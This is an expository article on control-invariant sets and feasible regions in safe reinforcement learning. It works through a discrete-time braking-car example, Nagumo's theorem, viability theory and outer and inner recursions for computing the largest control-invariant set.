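# Control-invariant sets and feasible regions in safe reinforcement learning

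## Why a state can satisfy its constraints and still be unsafe

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that maximize its reward. Safe RL adds constraints, such as that a car must not hit what is in front of it or that a robot arm must not strike its own base. Because brakes and motors have limits, a system can satisfy every constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating one later. A control-invariant set, a tool from control theory for this problem, is a set of states that a controller with limited actions can keep a system inside forever. When every state in the set also satisfies the constraints, papers on safe RL often call it a feasible region.

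### A car that cannot stop in time

A car drives straight at a fixed obstacle. Its distance to the obstacle is $d$ metres and its speed is $v$ metres per second. Time runs in steps of 0.1 s, and at each step a controller picks an acceleration $a$ between −10 and 0 m/s². The car can therefore brake or coast, but it cannot speed up. It cannot reverse either, since braking ends when the speed reaches zero. One step changes the two numbers as follows:

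$$d' = d - 0.1v, \qquad v' = v + 0.1a.$$

The car must not hit the obstacle, so $d \ge 0$ at every step. Setting $h = -d$ turns this constraint into $h \le 0$, a form that is easier to compare with other problems. The example comes from *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that uses it to compare controllers.

Suppose the car is 15 m from the obstacle, so the constraint holds, and it is moving at 20 m/s. The controller now brakes as hard as it can, which reduces the speed by 1 m/s at every step. The car covers 2.0 m in the first step, 1.9 m in the second, and 0.1 m less in each step after that. After nine steps it has covered 14.4 m and is still moving at 11 m/s, with 0.6 m left. The tenth step would take it another 1.1 m, so it hits the obstacle. Without braking, it would have collided at the eighth step, 0.2 s earlier.

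To stop from 20 m/s the car needs $0.1(20 + 19 + \dots + 1) = 21$ m. The same sum for any whole speed gives the stopping distance

$$D(v) = \frac{v(v+1)}{20},$$

and between whole speeds $D$ is a straight line. (For a speed $n + \theta$, with $n$ whole and $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the controller brakes fully for $n$ steps and then removes the leftover $\theta$ in one gentler step. The distance is $(n+1)(n+2\theta)/20$, so 20.5 m/s needs 22.05 m.) No other way of braking does better, because full braking gives the lowest possible speed at every later step and so leaves the car as far from the obstacle as it can be. If full braking ends in a collision, everything else does too.

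A car that decelerates smoothly at 10 m/s² stops in $v^2/20$ metres. From 20 m/s that is 20 m, one metre less than $D(v)$, because in the stepped model the car moves through each whole step at the speed it had at the start of the step. Yang and colleagues use the smooth formula as the boundary between states that can avoid the obstacle and states that cannot, although their simulated car moves in steps. The gap is only $v/20$ metres and would hardly show on a plot, but it can change whether a state is safe. According to the smooth formula, a car 20.5 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s can stop in time, but in the stepped model it hits the obstacle at the eighteenth step under full braking. A claim about every future step should therefore use $D(v)$ as the boundary.

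Checking the constraint one step ahead would not help. From 15 m and 20 m/s, the next distance is 13 m whatever the controller does, because an action changes the speed first and the distance only a step later. The check passes nine times in a row. Then, at 0.6 m and 11 m/s, every available action leads to a violation. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the general point that a rule that only keeps the system out of failure at each step may become impossible to obey, since failure is unavoidable from some states that have not yet failed.

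Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) observe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* that a car's controller needs to look ahead at most as long as the car takes to stop. From 20 m/s, that is 20 steps, or two seconds. Their algorithm relies on a more general assumption that once a violation is unavoidable, it occurs within some fixed number of steps. This is plausible for a car because it has brakes, but the assumption excludes systems that can drift toward a violation for an arbitrarily long time.

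### The car in the language of reinforcement learning

The state of the car is the pair $x = (d, v)$, which, together with the actions still to come, determines everything that will happen. The action, usually written $u$, is the acceleration. The dynamics, $x' = f(x, u)$, are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state. "Always brake at 10 m/s²" is a policy, and so is a neural network that takes $d$ and $v$ as input and returns an acceleration. Some policies assign probabilities to actions instead, but a single action per state is enough for the car. A trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from a starting state under a policy.

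The reward function $r(x, u)$ expresses the controller's goals, apart from not crashing, as a number for each step. Yang and colleagues use $r = -a^2$, which penalises hard braking. RL methods add up the rewards along a trajectory with weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ to get the return. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With their value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state under that policy.

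States, actions, dynamics, rewards and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. In general the next state may be random, though the car's motion is not. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high return in an MDP, typically from experience of the system and without being given $f$ in advance. Classical control engineering more often starts from a known $f$. The mathematical problem is the same in both cases, and with safety included it is a constrained optimal control problem:

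$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(x_t, u_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \quad h(x_t) \le 0 \;\text{ for } t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

Here $u_t$ is the action that $\pi$ assigns to $x_t$, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states in which the system may start.

The discount factor reduces the weight of distant rewards, but the constraint applies equally at every step, so a collision at step 1,000 violates it just as one at step 1 does. No amount of reward can offset a violation. Without the constraint, the car's best policy would be never to brake, because coasting earns a return of zero and any braking makes the return negative. The constraint requires the policy to brake, and the reward only determines how it brakes.

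The problem may also have no solution. If the car sometimes starts at 15 m and 20 m/s, no policy satisfies the constraint from every starting state, whatever the reward. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) therefore imposes the constraint only on starting states from which some policy can satisfy it. This requires knowing which states those are, and in most problems nobody knows that beforehand.

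### Three questions about one state

The word "safe" runs together three questions that one can ask about a state:

1. Does the state satisfy the constraint now?
2. Is there any policy that would satisfy the constraint from this state at every future step?
3. Does the policy actually in use satisfy it from this state at every future step?

The value of $h$ at the current state determines whether the constraint holds now, but whether any policy can keep satisfying it also depends on the dynamics and the action limits. The example car can keep satisfying its constraint exactly when $d \ge D(v)$, so better brakes could make an unsafe state safe without changing the constraint. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to systems that override an unsafe controller, gives a more extreme example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not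 hit the wall yet, but with the example car's brakes it would need about 102 m to stop.

Several papers call a state irrecoverable if it satisfies the constraint now but no policy can prevent a later violation. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) also classifies these states by the number of steps within which a violation is certain whatever the controller does. By that measure, the car at 15 m and 20 m/s is 10-irrecoverable. For systems with random transitions, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no fixed policy avoids failure for all time with probability 1 from a state outside the largest set in which a controller can keep the system. More training does not help in an irrecoverable state, so the only remedy is to act before the system enters one.

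In other cases, the car could stay safe from its current state, but the policy it follows leads to a collision. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, full braking would stop the car with 9 m to spare. A policy that brakes at a constant 5 m/s² needs 41 m, so the car hits the obstacle after two seconds at roughly 10 m/s. From 50 m, the same policy stops in time, with an undiscounted braking penalty of 1,000, compared with 2,000 for full braking. Optimizing the reward can therefore move a learner toward this gentler policy, even though its safety depends on where the car starts.

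Trained policies can also fail in this way. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, trained five safe RL algorithms on a braking car with the same form of dynamics and tested each resulting policy from the same 15 starting states. Their own algorithm and an older one, CPO, avoided the obstacle from all 15, while PPO-Lag, P3O and CUP each failed to stop in time from at least one. Since two policies succeeded everywhere, it was possible to stop safely from every starting state, and the failures were due to the policies. The CPO policy was safe, but its cost was on average 39.44% above the optimum, against 1.05% for the paper's own algorithm. These results show that methods built to respect constraints can fail even on a task whose solution can be written in one line, though a single small problem with 15 starting states is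 weak evidence of how the algorithms rank elsewhere.

### One phrase, several sets

Papers in this literature use the same phrase for different sets, and Yang and colleagues criticize the inconsistent terminology in earlier work on feasibility in RL. For Yu and colleagues, the "safe set" contains every state that satisfies the constraint now, including those from which a crash is certain. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) defines its "user-specified safe set" the same way, as does *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which notes that its usage differs from that of some other safe RL papers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* reserves "safe set" for a smaller set that the controller can keep the system inside. *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, a 2026 paper on robot arms by Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, nearly reverses Yu's vocabulary. Its "feasible"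 states are those that meet the constraint now, and it first uses "safe set" as a synonym for a control-invariant set, then widens the term to include sets that the system may leave for a few steps before coming back.

| Source | States that satisfy the constraint now | States from which some policy can satisfy it forever |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | safe set | largest feasible set |
| Hao and colleagues | safe set | largest feasible set |
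| *Learning Barrier Certificates* | user-specified safe set | viable states |
| *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* | safe states | viability kernel (here over a finite horizon, with high probability) |
| *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* | constraint set, or allowable set | viability kernel, the largest possible safe set |
| Thomas and colleagues | no separate name | safe states |
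| Lunardi and colleagues | feasible state set | viability kernel |
| Yang and colleagues | constrained set | maximum endlessly feasible region |

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) defines "feasible" in a way that the table leaves out. A state is feasible under a policy if the expected total cost from that state stays within a limit. Unless the limit is zero, a state can meet this definition even if the policy sometimes violates the constraint.

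Sign conventions also differ between papers. *CAPSULE* (2026) follows a common practice in control theory and defines its safe set by $h(x) \ge 0$, so positive values are safe. If you copy a formula from such a paper into a program that treats positive values as violations, the safe and unsafe states are swapped.

From here on, $h(x) \le 0$ means that the state satisfies the constraint, and the constraint set is the set of all such states, regardless of whether later states satisfy it. The maximal feasible region, also called the viability kernel, is the set of states from which at least one policy satisfies the constraint at every future step. The feasible region of a policy is the set of states from which that particular policy does so, and it always lies inside the maximal one. For the car, the constraint set is $d \ge 0$ and the maximal feasible region is $d \ge D(v)$. At 20 m/s, the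 maximal feasible region begins at 21 m, while the feasible region of the policy that brakes at 5 m/s² begins at 41 m.

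## What a control-invariant set is

A car with $d \ge D(v)$ can brake fully for one step and still have $d \ge D(v)$ afterwards, so it can do the same at every later step. Checking single steps is therefore enough to show that the car can stay safe forever, and control invariance is the general form of that check.

### Invariance with and without a fixed policy

Suppose first that the policy $\pi$ is fixed. A set $S$ of states is forward invariant under $\pi$ if every step that starts in $S$ also ends in $S$:

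$$x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, \pi(x)) \in S.$$

Since the next state is also in $S$, the same holds at every later step, so the system never leaves $S$. Many control papers use the term "positively invariant" instead.

Control invariance leaves the policy open. Write $U(x)$ for the actions available in state $x$. A set $S$ is control invariant if every state in it has at least one available action that keeps the system in $S$:

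$$\text{for every } x \in S \text{ there is a } u \in U(x) \text{ with } f(x, u) \in S.$$

If every state has only one available action, the definitions of control-invariant and positively invariant sets coincide. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) introduces positively invariant sets as the special case without a control variable.

For the car, take the set $d \ge D(v)$ and call $d - D(v)$ the margin. One step of full braking reduces the distance by $0.1v$. It also reduces the stopping distance by

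$$D(v) - D(v-1) = \frac{v(v+1) - (v-1)v}{20} = 0.1v,$$

and the formula for speeds between whole numbers gives the same result. The margin stays exactly constant, so a car that starts with a margin of zero or more keeps it, and the set is control invariant.

For a car at 20 m/s, the feasible region of the policy that brakes at 5 m/s² begins at 41 m. This region is also control invariant, because the car never leaves it under that policy. It remains control invariant if the car can brake harder than the policy does. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) states the general rule that enlarging the set of available actions preserves control invariance. The rule holds because the definition requires only one suitable action per state, and adding actions does not remove it.

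Neither definition includes the constraint $h(x) \le 0$. The car cannot reverse, so once its distance is negative, it stays negative. The set $d < 0$ is therefore forward invariant under every policy, even though every state in it is a collision. The constraint set $d \ge 0$ is not control invariant, because it contains the car at 0.6 m and 11 m/s, whose next distance is −0.5 m whatever the controller does. A feasible region must be control invariant and lie inside the constraint set. The set of all stopped states with $d \ge 0$ meets both conditions, but a controller confined to it could never move the car, so the size of the set also matters.

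The set $d \ge v^2/20$, which comes from the smooth stopping formula, fails less obviously. Under full braking from a speed of at least 1 m/s, $d - v^2/20$ falls by 0.05 m at every step. A moving car that starts on the boundary is therefore outside the set one step later, even if it brakes as hard as it can. The one-step check finds this error without simulating the car until it crashes.

### The largest control-invariant set

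Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be control invariant, and pick any state in their union. If the state lies in $S_1$, some action keeps the system in $S_1$ and hence in the union. The same holds for $S_2$. The union is therefore control invariant, and the argument works for any number of sets, even infinitely many.

The union of all control-invariant sets inside the constraint set is itself a control-invariant set inside the constraint set. It contains every other such set, so it is the unique largest one, although it may be empty. We call it $S^*$. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Input Delays* (2020) uses this argument to introduce the maximal set that it then computes.

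The intersection of two control-invariant sets may not be control invariant. Suppose a system has three states, $a$, $b$ and $c$. From $a$ it must move to $b or $c$, and it then stays there forever. The sets $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c\}$ are control invariant, but their intersection $\{a\}$ is not, because every action leads out of it. The two sets rely on different actions at $a$, and the system can take only one of them. Under a fixed policy, intersections of forward-invariant sets are always forward invariant.

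This matters when a system has several constraints. Suppose $b$ violates a limit on speed and $c$ violates a limit on temperature. Then $\{a, c\}$ is a feasible region for the speed limit and $\{a, b\}$ is one for the temperature limit. State $a$ belongs to both, yet no action from $a$ respects both limits. Intersecting feasible regions computed separately for each constraint therefore may not give a feasible region for all the constraints together.

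The maximal feasible region equals $S^*$, although its definition involves whole trajectories and the definition of $S^*$ involves only single steps. One can prove this by showing that each set contains the other.

Suppose first that $x_0$ is in $S^*$. Some action leads to a state $x_1$ in $S^*$, another leads from there to a state $x_2$ in $S^*$, and so on. All these states satisfy the constraint because $S^*$ lies inside the constraint set.

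Suppose instead that some infinite trajectory $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ satisfies the constraint at every step. The set of its states $\{x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots\}$ is control-invariant, because the action taken at each $x_t$ leads to $x_{t+1}$, which is also in the set. This set lies inside the constraint set, and $S^*$ contains every such control-invariant set, so $S^*$ contains $x_0$.

The maximal control-invariant set can be defined in either of these equivalent ways. *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (2013) defines it as the set of states that admissible inputs can keep inside the constraints forever, whereas the 2020 paper on input delays defines it as the union of all control-invariant sets within the constraints.

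The equivalence also shows why it is easier to certify a state as safe than as unsafe. One control-invariant set, however small, that contains the state and lies inside the constraint set is enough to certify it as safe, whereas proving it unsafe requires showing that every trajectory from it leaves the constraint set. For the car, the earlier comparison with full braking shows this for every state with $d < D(v)$, so the set $d \ge D(v)$ is all of $S^*$, not just one of many feasible regions.

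In *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, Bertsekas (1972) proved the equivalence for systems with unknown disturbances, where the controller must keep the state inside for every disturbance in a given set. A disturbed system has no single trajectory to collect into a set, so his proof works by contradiction. If the controller can keep the state inside forever from $x_0$, but some possible next state lies outside $S^*$, then some sequence of disturbances eventually forces a violation from that next state. This contradicts the assumption about $x_0$. He also constructed examples in which a controller can satisfy the constraint for any finite number of steps chosen in advance, but not forever.

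### From suitable actions to a usable policy

For a state $x$ in a control-invariant set $S$, let $U_S(x)$ be the set of available actions that keep the next state in $S$. A policy that always picks an action from $U_S(x)$ makes $S$ forward invariant. The policy can choose each action from the current state alone, without using past states or the time. Bertsekas proved that whenever a time-varying policy can keep the state inside, a policy that depends only on the current state can too.

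At 20 m/s, with $S$ equal to $d \ge D(v)$, the car has these choices:

| Distance now | Distance after one step | Accelerations in $U_S(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 21 m | 19 m | −10 m/s² only |
| 22 m | 20 m | −10 to −5 m/s² |
| 23 m or more | 21 m or more | all, including coasting |

The controller can choose whichever action earns the most reward when the state is far from the boundary of $S$, but on the boundary only one action keeps the state in $S$. For example, a car at 21 m that coasts for one step leaves $S$.

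Besides picking a suitable action in each state, a policy may need to be measurable or continuous. If the system is random, the policy must be measurable, a technical condition without which the probabilities of trajectories may be undefined. Bertsekas showed that a measurable choice exists under continuity and compactness conditions. A continuous policy is harder to obtain. Suppose a robot is about to pass a pillar that blocks all sideways positions strictly between −1 and 1. The robot is at sideways position $y$ and can make one more move, of at most 1 in either direction. From $y = 0.2$ it must move at least 0.8 to the right, and from $y = -0.2$ at least 0.8 to the left. From $y = 0$ it can escape either way, but only with a full move. Every state has a suitable action, but a safe policy has to jump from −1 to 1 as $y$ passes through zero. A neural network with the usual continuous output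 would produce intermediate moves for some positions near zero, and from those positions the robot would hit the pillar.

Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, note that continuous choices of this kind exist only under restrictive assumptions. Michael's selection theorem, a standard result, guarantees one if each set of suitable actions is closed and convex and if every suitable action has suitable actions close to it at all neighbouring states. The pillar example violates convexity because at $y = 0$ the robot can move by −1 or 1 but not by any amount in between. The car example satisfies convexity because the suitable accelerations always form an interval, and full braking that eases off as the car comes to rest is already a continuous policy.

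*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) also derives a control-invariant set, but starts from a backup policy and a small set in which a known controller can keep the system. The derived set contains all states from which the backup policy reaches the small set within a time limit without violating the constraint. It is control invariant by construction, but its size depends on the backup policy and the time limit. In the car example, suppose the small set contains all stopped cars in front of the obstacle, the backup policy brakes at 5 m/s², and the time limit is three seconds. The derived set then contains no speed above 15 m/s, and at 15 m/s it requires a distance of at least 23.25 m, although full braking needs only 12 m.

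### Nagumo's condition in continuous time

In continuous time, the dynamics give a velocity $\dot{x} = f(x)$ rather than a next state, so we check whether this velocity carries the state out of $S$. A state in the interior of $S$ cannot leave immediately, whatever its velocity, so we only need to check the boundary.

Nagumo (1942) turned this observation into a theorem. Its modern form uses the contingent cone, which contains the directions that point into $S$ or along its boundary. A direction $w$ belongs to the cone $T_S(x)$ if

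$$\liminf_{\eta \to 0^+} \frac{\operatorname{dist}(x + \eta w,\, S)}{\eta} = 0,$$

which means that, for arbitrarily small steps in direction $w$, the distance from $S$ is negligible compared with the length of the step. For a closed set $S$ and a continuous $f$, a solution that stays in $S$ for at least some time exists from every state in $S$ exactly when $f(x) \in T_S(x)$ for every $x$ in $S$. If $f$ is also bounded, Aubin and Cellina obtain a solution that stays forever.

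If $S$ consists of the states with $\varphi(x) \le 0$ for a smooth function $\varphi$ whose gradient is nonzero on the boundary, the condition becomes

$$\nabla\varphi(x) \cdot f(x) \le 0 \quad \text{wherever } \varphi(x) = 0.$$

On the boundary of the set, $\varphi$ must not be increasing as the state moves, and its gradient must be nonzero. Without the second condition, the first can hold even when the state leaves the set. For example, if $\varphi(x) = x^3$ and $\dot{x} = 1$, the product of the gradient and the velocity is zero at the boundary point $x = 0$, but the state still crosses the boundary with speed 1.

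With a controller, the velocity is $f(x, u)$, and it is enough that at each boundary state some available $u$ satisfies the condition. In continuous time the car obeys $\dot{d} = -v$ and $\dot{v} = a$. For the set $d \ge v^2/20$, take $\varphi = v^2/20 - d$, which gives

$$\nabla\varphi \cdot f = \frac{v}{10}a + v = v\left(1 + \frac{a}{10}\right).$$

With $a = -10$ this is zero, so under full braking the car's state moves along the boundary without leaving the set. The same set failed the test in the stepped model because a straight step along the curved boundary ends slightly outside the set. Checking only the boundary is not enough in discrete time, because one step can take the state from the interior to outside the set, as it does for the car at 0.6 m and 11 m/s.

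The product is exactly zero, which leaves no margin for error. If the real brakes managed only 9.9 m/s², a moving car on the boundary would leave the set. Livesay (2025), in *Nagumo’s Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones*, develops a stricter version of the theorem because a model only approximates the real system. The Dubovitskij-Miljutin cone contains only directions that still lead into the set when changed slightly.

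Nagumo's condition guarantees that some solution stays in the set, but not that all of them do. For $\dot{x} = \sqrt{|x|}$ and the set $\{0\}$, the solution $x(t) = 0$ stays, but $x(t) = t^2/4$ starts at the same point and leaves. In *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, Aubin (1999) therefore calls a set viable if at least one solution from each state stays in it, and invariant if all of them do. For a closed set, the two properties are equivalent when each starting state has only one solution.

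For the controlled theorem, Aubin and Cellina also require the velocities available at each state to form a compact convex set that does not suddenly grow when the state changes slightly. Convexity means the set includes averages of its velocities, which a real actuator can often approximate by switching rapidly between two actions.

Tangent cones are still useful where the gradient formula fails. A neural network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, is piecewise linear. A set described by such a network has corners where linear pieces meet and the network has no single gradient. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) therefore uses the controlled form of Nagumo's theorem and computes the tangent cone at these corners from the linear pieces that meet there.

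A boundary condition can also demand a sudden change of action. Aubin and Frankowska (1989), in *Dynamic Regulation of Controlled Systems, Inertia Principle and Heavy Viable Solutions*, consider the consumption $x$ of a scarce good, which grows exponentially unless a price $u \ge 0$ slows it down: $\dot{x} = \alpha x - u$, with $x$ between 0 and $b$. Strictly between the limits, every price is allowed. At $x = b$ the price must be at least $\alpha b$. A regulator who can change the price instantly may leave it at zero until consumption reaches the limit. If the price can change at a rate of at most $c$, a regulator with a price of zero has to start raising it by the time consumption reaches

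$$\frac{c}{\alpha^2}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha^2 b/c}\right).$$

With $\alpha$, $b$ and $c$ all equal to 1, that is at about 0.63 instead of 1. The rate limit makes the current price part of the state, and some combinations of consumption and price that satisfy the constraint are no longer recoverable. The same applies to a car whose brakes take time to build up pressure.

### From differential equations to control

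Nagumo's paper concerned ordinary differential equations without a controller. The cone in the modern statement came from geometry, where Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi introduced it independently around 1930. Aubin reports that Severi pointed out that his own work was slightly earlier.

In control engineering, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, studied how feedback can keep an uncertain system within specified regions. Bertsekas extended the question to infinite time the following year. At the time, engineers usually kept a system near a reference point by minimising a cost that grew with the deviation. Bertsekas instead required the state to stay in a specified region, which he described as equivalent to a cost of zero if every constraint holds at all times and infinity otherwise. He acknowledged that this formulation penalises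 large and small deviations equally, which may be undesirable in some situations.

Viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin developed from the 1970s onwards, had a different motivation. Aubin and Cellina argue that optimal control presupposes a decision maker who knows the future and chooses a whole trajectory at the start. Economies and biological populations have no such decision maker and no criterion to optimise, but they must stay within certain limits to survive. Aubin and Frankowska define the viability kernel as the largest closed viable set inside the constraints and show, under assumptions like those above, that it consists of exactly the states from which at least one solution stays within the constraints for all time. This result is the continuous-time counterpart of the equivalence for $S^*$.

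*Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveys the use of positively invariant sets in constrained control, robustness analysis, controller design and optimisation. The subject was already large by then, and the survey has 178 references.

### Regions of attraction, reachable sets and invariant subspaces

A region of attraction contains the states from which a system under a given policy converges to a particular resting state or set of resting states. Convergence does not guarantee that the system satisfies its constraints. Under full braking, the car comes to rest from every state in the model, but if it starts 15 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, it stops 6 m past it. Conversely, a robot that patrols a corridor forever can stay in a control-invariant set without converging to a resting state.

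A reachable set contains the states that a system can get to from a given start. After one step from 15 m and 20 m/s, the car can be at 13 m with any speed from 19 to 20 m/s. This describes where the car can go, but not whether the controller can keep it inside a given set. Working backwards from collisions gives the states that lead to one whatever the controller does, which are exactly the states outside the maximal feasible region. The terms are easy to confuse because Bertsekas calls a control-invariant set "strongly reachable".

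Giuseppe Basile and Giovanni Marro introduced controlled invariant subspaces for linear systems in 1969. For a system $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, a subspace $V$ is controlled invariant if some input can keep the state in $V$ from every start in $V$, which holds exactly when $AV \subseteq V + \operatorname{Im} B$. This condition places no limit on the size of the input, and every subspace except $\{0\}$ is unbounded. Limiting the input can shrink the set of states that a controller can keep within a constraint. For example, in the discrete-time system $x' = 2x + u$ with the constraint $|x| \le 10$, a controller with unlimited $u$ can keep the state in the interval from every start in it. If $|u| \le 1$, the controller can hold the state at $x = 1$ by choosing $u = -1$, but from $x = 1.1$ the same input leads to 1.2, then 1.4, then 1.8, and even with this best choice the state passes 10 at the seventh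 step. The largest control-invariant set inside the constraint set therefore shrinks from $[-10, 10]$ to $[-1, 1]$.

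## Computing the largest control-invariant set

For the car, full braking is clearly the best action in every state, so considering that action alone was enough to find $S^*$, the largest control-invariant set inside the constraint set. Most systems have no such action, so $S^*$ must be computed. The standard method starts with the constraint set and repeatedly removes the states from which every action leads outside the remaining set.

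### Deleting states pass by pass

For a set $C$, let $\operatorname{Pre}(C)$ contain the states from which some action leads into $C$ in one step:

$$\operatorname{Pre}(C) = \{x : f(x, u) \in C \text{ for some } u \in U(x)\}.$$

The recursion is

$$C_0 = \{x : h(x) \le 0\}, \qquad C_{k+1} = C_k \cap \operatorname{Pre}(C_k).$$

The set $C_1$ contains the states that satisfy the constraint now and from which some action keeps it satisfied at the next step. In general, $C_k$ contains the states that satisfy the constraint now and from which some sequence of actions keeps it satisfied at each of the next $k$ steps.

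For the car, $C_0$ is $d \ge 0$. The next distance is $d - 0.1v$ whatever the controller does, so $C_1$ is $d \ge 0.1v$. To be in $C_2$, the car must also be able to reach a next state with $d' \ge 0.1v'$. Full braking makes this easiest, so from 1 m/s upwards the required distance is $0.1v + 0.1(v-1)$. Each further pass adds the distance that the car covers in one more step of full braking, until it has stopped. At 20 m/s the requirement grows as follows:

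| Passes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required distance (m) | 0 | 2 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 9 | 14.4 | 15.5 | 19.5 | 21 |

After pass 20 it stays at 21 m, which is $D(20)$. The tenth pass deletes the state in which the car is at 15 m and 20 m/s. The number of the pass that deletes a state is always the smallest number of steps within which a violation is certain.

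The recursion never deletes a state of $S^*$. Each such state has an action that leads back into $S^*$, so if $C_k$ contains $S^*$, then $C_{k+1}$ does too. Every $C_k$ is therefore an outer approximation of $S^*$, meaning a set that contains it, and any state that a pass deletes is unsafe.

Stopping the algorithm early can leave unsafe states in the set. After ten passes, $C_{10}$ still contains the state at 16 m and 20 m/s, from which the car will hit the obstacle at the eleventh step. Suppose the controller may take any action that keeps the next state in $C_{10}$. At 21.5 m and 20 m/s, the car can still stop with half a metre to spare. Coasting for one step takes it to 19.5 m, which the rule permits because $C_{10}$ includes states with as little as 15.5 m at that speed. But the car still needs 21 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid the obstacle.

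More passes fix this only if they continue until a pass leaves the set unchanged. If $C_{k+1}$ is smaller than $C_k$, then $C_k$ contains a state from which every action leads out of $C_k$, so it is not control invariant. If the two sets are equal, $C_k$ is control invariant and contains $S^*$, so it equals $S^*$. Bertsekas proved in *Infinite Time Reachability* that a set is control invariant exactly when one pass leaves it unchanged, and that this also holds for systems with disturbances.

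### Growing outwards from a stopped car

The alternative is to begin with a small control-invariant set $I_0$ inside the constraint set and add states that can reach it:

$$I_{k+1} = C_0 \cap \operatorname{Pre}(I_k).$$

Since $I_0$ is control invariant, each set contains the one before it. Every state in $I_{k+1}$ has an action that leads into $I_k$ and hence into $I_{k+1}$, so every set in the sequence is control invariant. These sets are inner approximations, and an engineer can stop after any pass and use the result.

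For the car, let $I_0$ contain all stopped cars with $d \ge 0$. The first pass adds the cars that can stop in one step, those with $v \le 1$ and $d \ge 0.1v$. After $k$ passes, the set contains every car with $v \le k$ and $d \ge D(v)$. After ten passes, the boundary at 10 m/s is exact, at 5.5 m, but the set contains no car at 20 m/s, even one a kilometre from the obstacle. A controller confined to $I_{10}$ would never crash, but it would have to keep the car unnecessarily slow.

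The inner method finds only states that can reach $I_0$ without violating the constraint. In the earlier system, where state $a$ leads to $b$ or $c$ and the system then stays there, growing the set from $\{b\}$ gives $\{a, b\}$ and never finds $c$. Starting from stopped cars works in the car example because every car that can stay safe can also stop.

Growth can also stall when states approach the starting set without ever reaching it. *Invariant Approximations of the Maximal Invariant Set or “Encircling the Square”* (Raković and Fiacchini, 2008) gives an example with two coordinates, each limited to values between −3 and 3, and no controller. At every step the first coordinate halves and then receives a disturbance of at most 1 in either direction, while the second shrinks by a constant factor. The whole square is invariant, and so is the segment where the second coordinate is zero. If the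 computation starts from that segment, it adds nothing, because the second coordinate of every other state shrinks but never reaches zero.

To avoid this, Raković and Fiacchini start from a set $S$ that has the origin in its interior and that the dynamics map into a smaller copy $\theta S$, with $\theta < 1$, even under disturbances. They first scale $S$ to the largest copy that fits inside the constraint set. At each pass, they enlarge the copy by a factor of $1/\theta$ and intersect it with the outer iterate $C_k$. Each intersection is invariant and at least as large as the one before. Once the enlarged copy covers the constraint set, the intersection equals the largest invariant set. The number of passes that suffices is known in advance. For example, 11 passes are enough if $\theta$ is 0.8 and the covering copy is ten times the size of the first. The method applies to stable linear systems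 under a fixed policy, so it does not by itself choose the actions.

### When the recursion ends, and when it only converges

With finitely many states and actions, the outer recursion ends because every pass either deletes at least one state or changes nothing. The car has infinitely many states, but if its speed cannot exceed 40 m/s, the recursion still ends after 40 passes. Without a speed limit, it never ends, because after $k$ passes the required distance is still too short at every speed above $k$ m/s.

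A speed limit does not help every system. For the earlier system $x' = 2x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$ and $|x| \le 10$, $S^*$ is $[-1, 1]$. If $C_k$ is the interval $[-c, c]$, a state $x$ can reach it when $2|x| - 1 \le c$, so the next bound is $(c+1)/2$. The bounds start at 10, 5.5, 3.25 and 2.125, and equal $1 + 9/2^k$ after $k$ passes. They approach 1 without reaching it, so every iterate contains states that no controller can keep safe. The inner method, started from $\{0\}$, gives the bounds $1 - 1/2^k$, which approach 1 from below. After ten passes of each method, the two bounds differ by less than 0.01, so safety remains unsettled only for states in two thin strips near −1 and 1.

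For a stable linear system under a fixed policy, the outer recursion ends after finitely many passes if the smallest invariant set lies strictly inside the constraints. This guarantee does not generally extend to systems with a control input, as Fiacchini and Alamir note in *Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017), and the interval example shows why.

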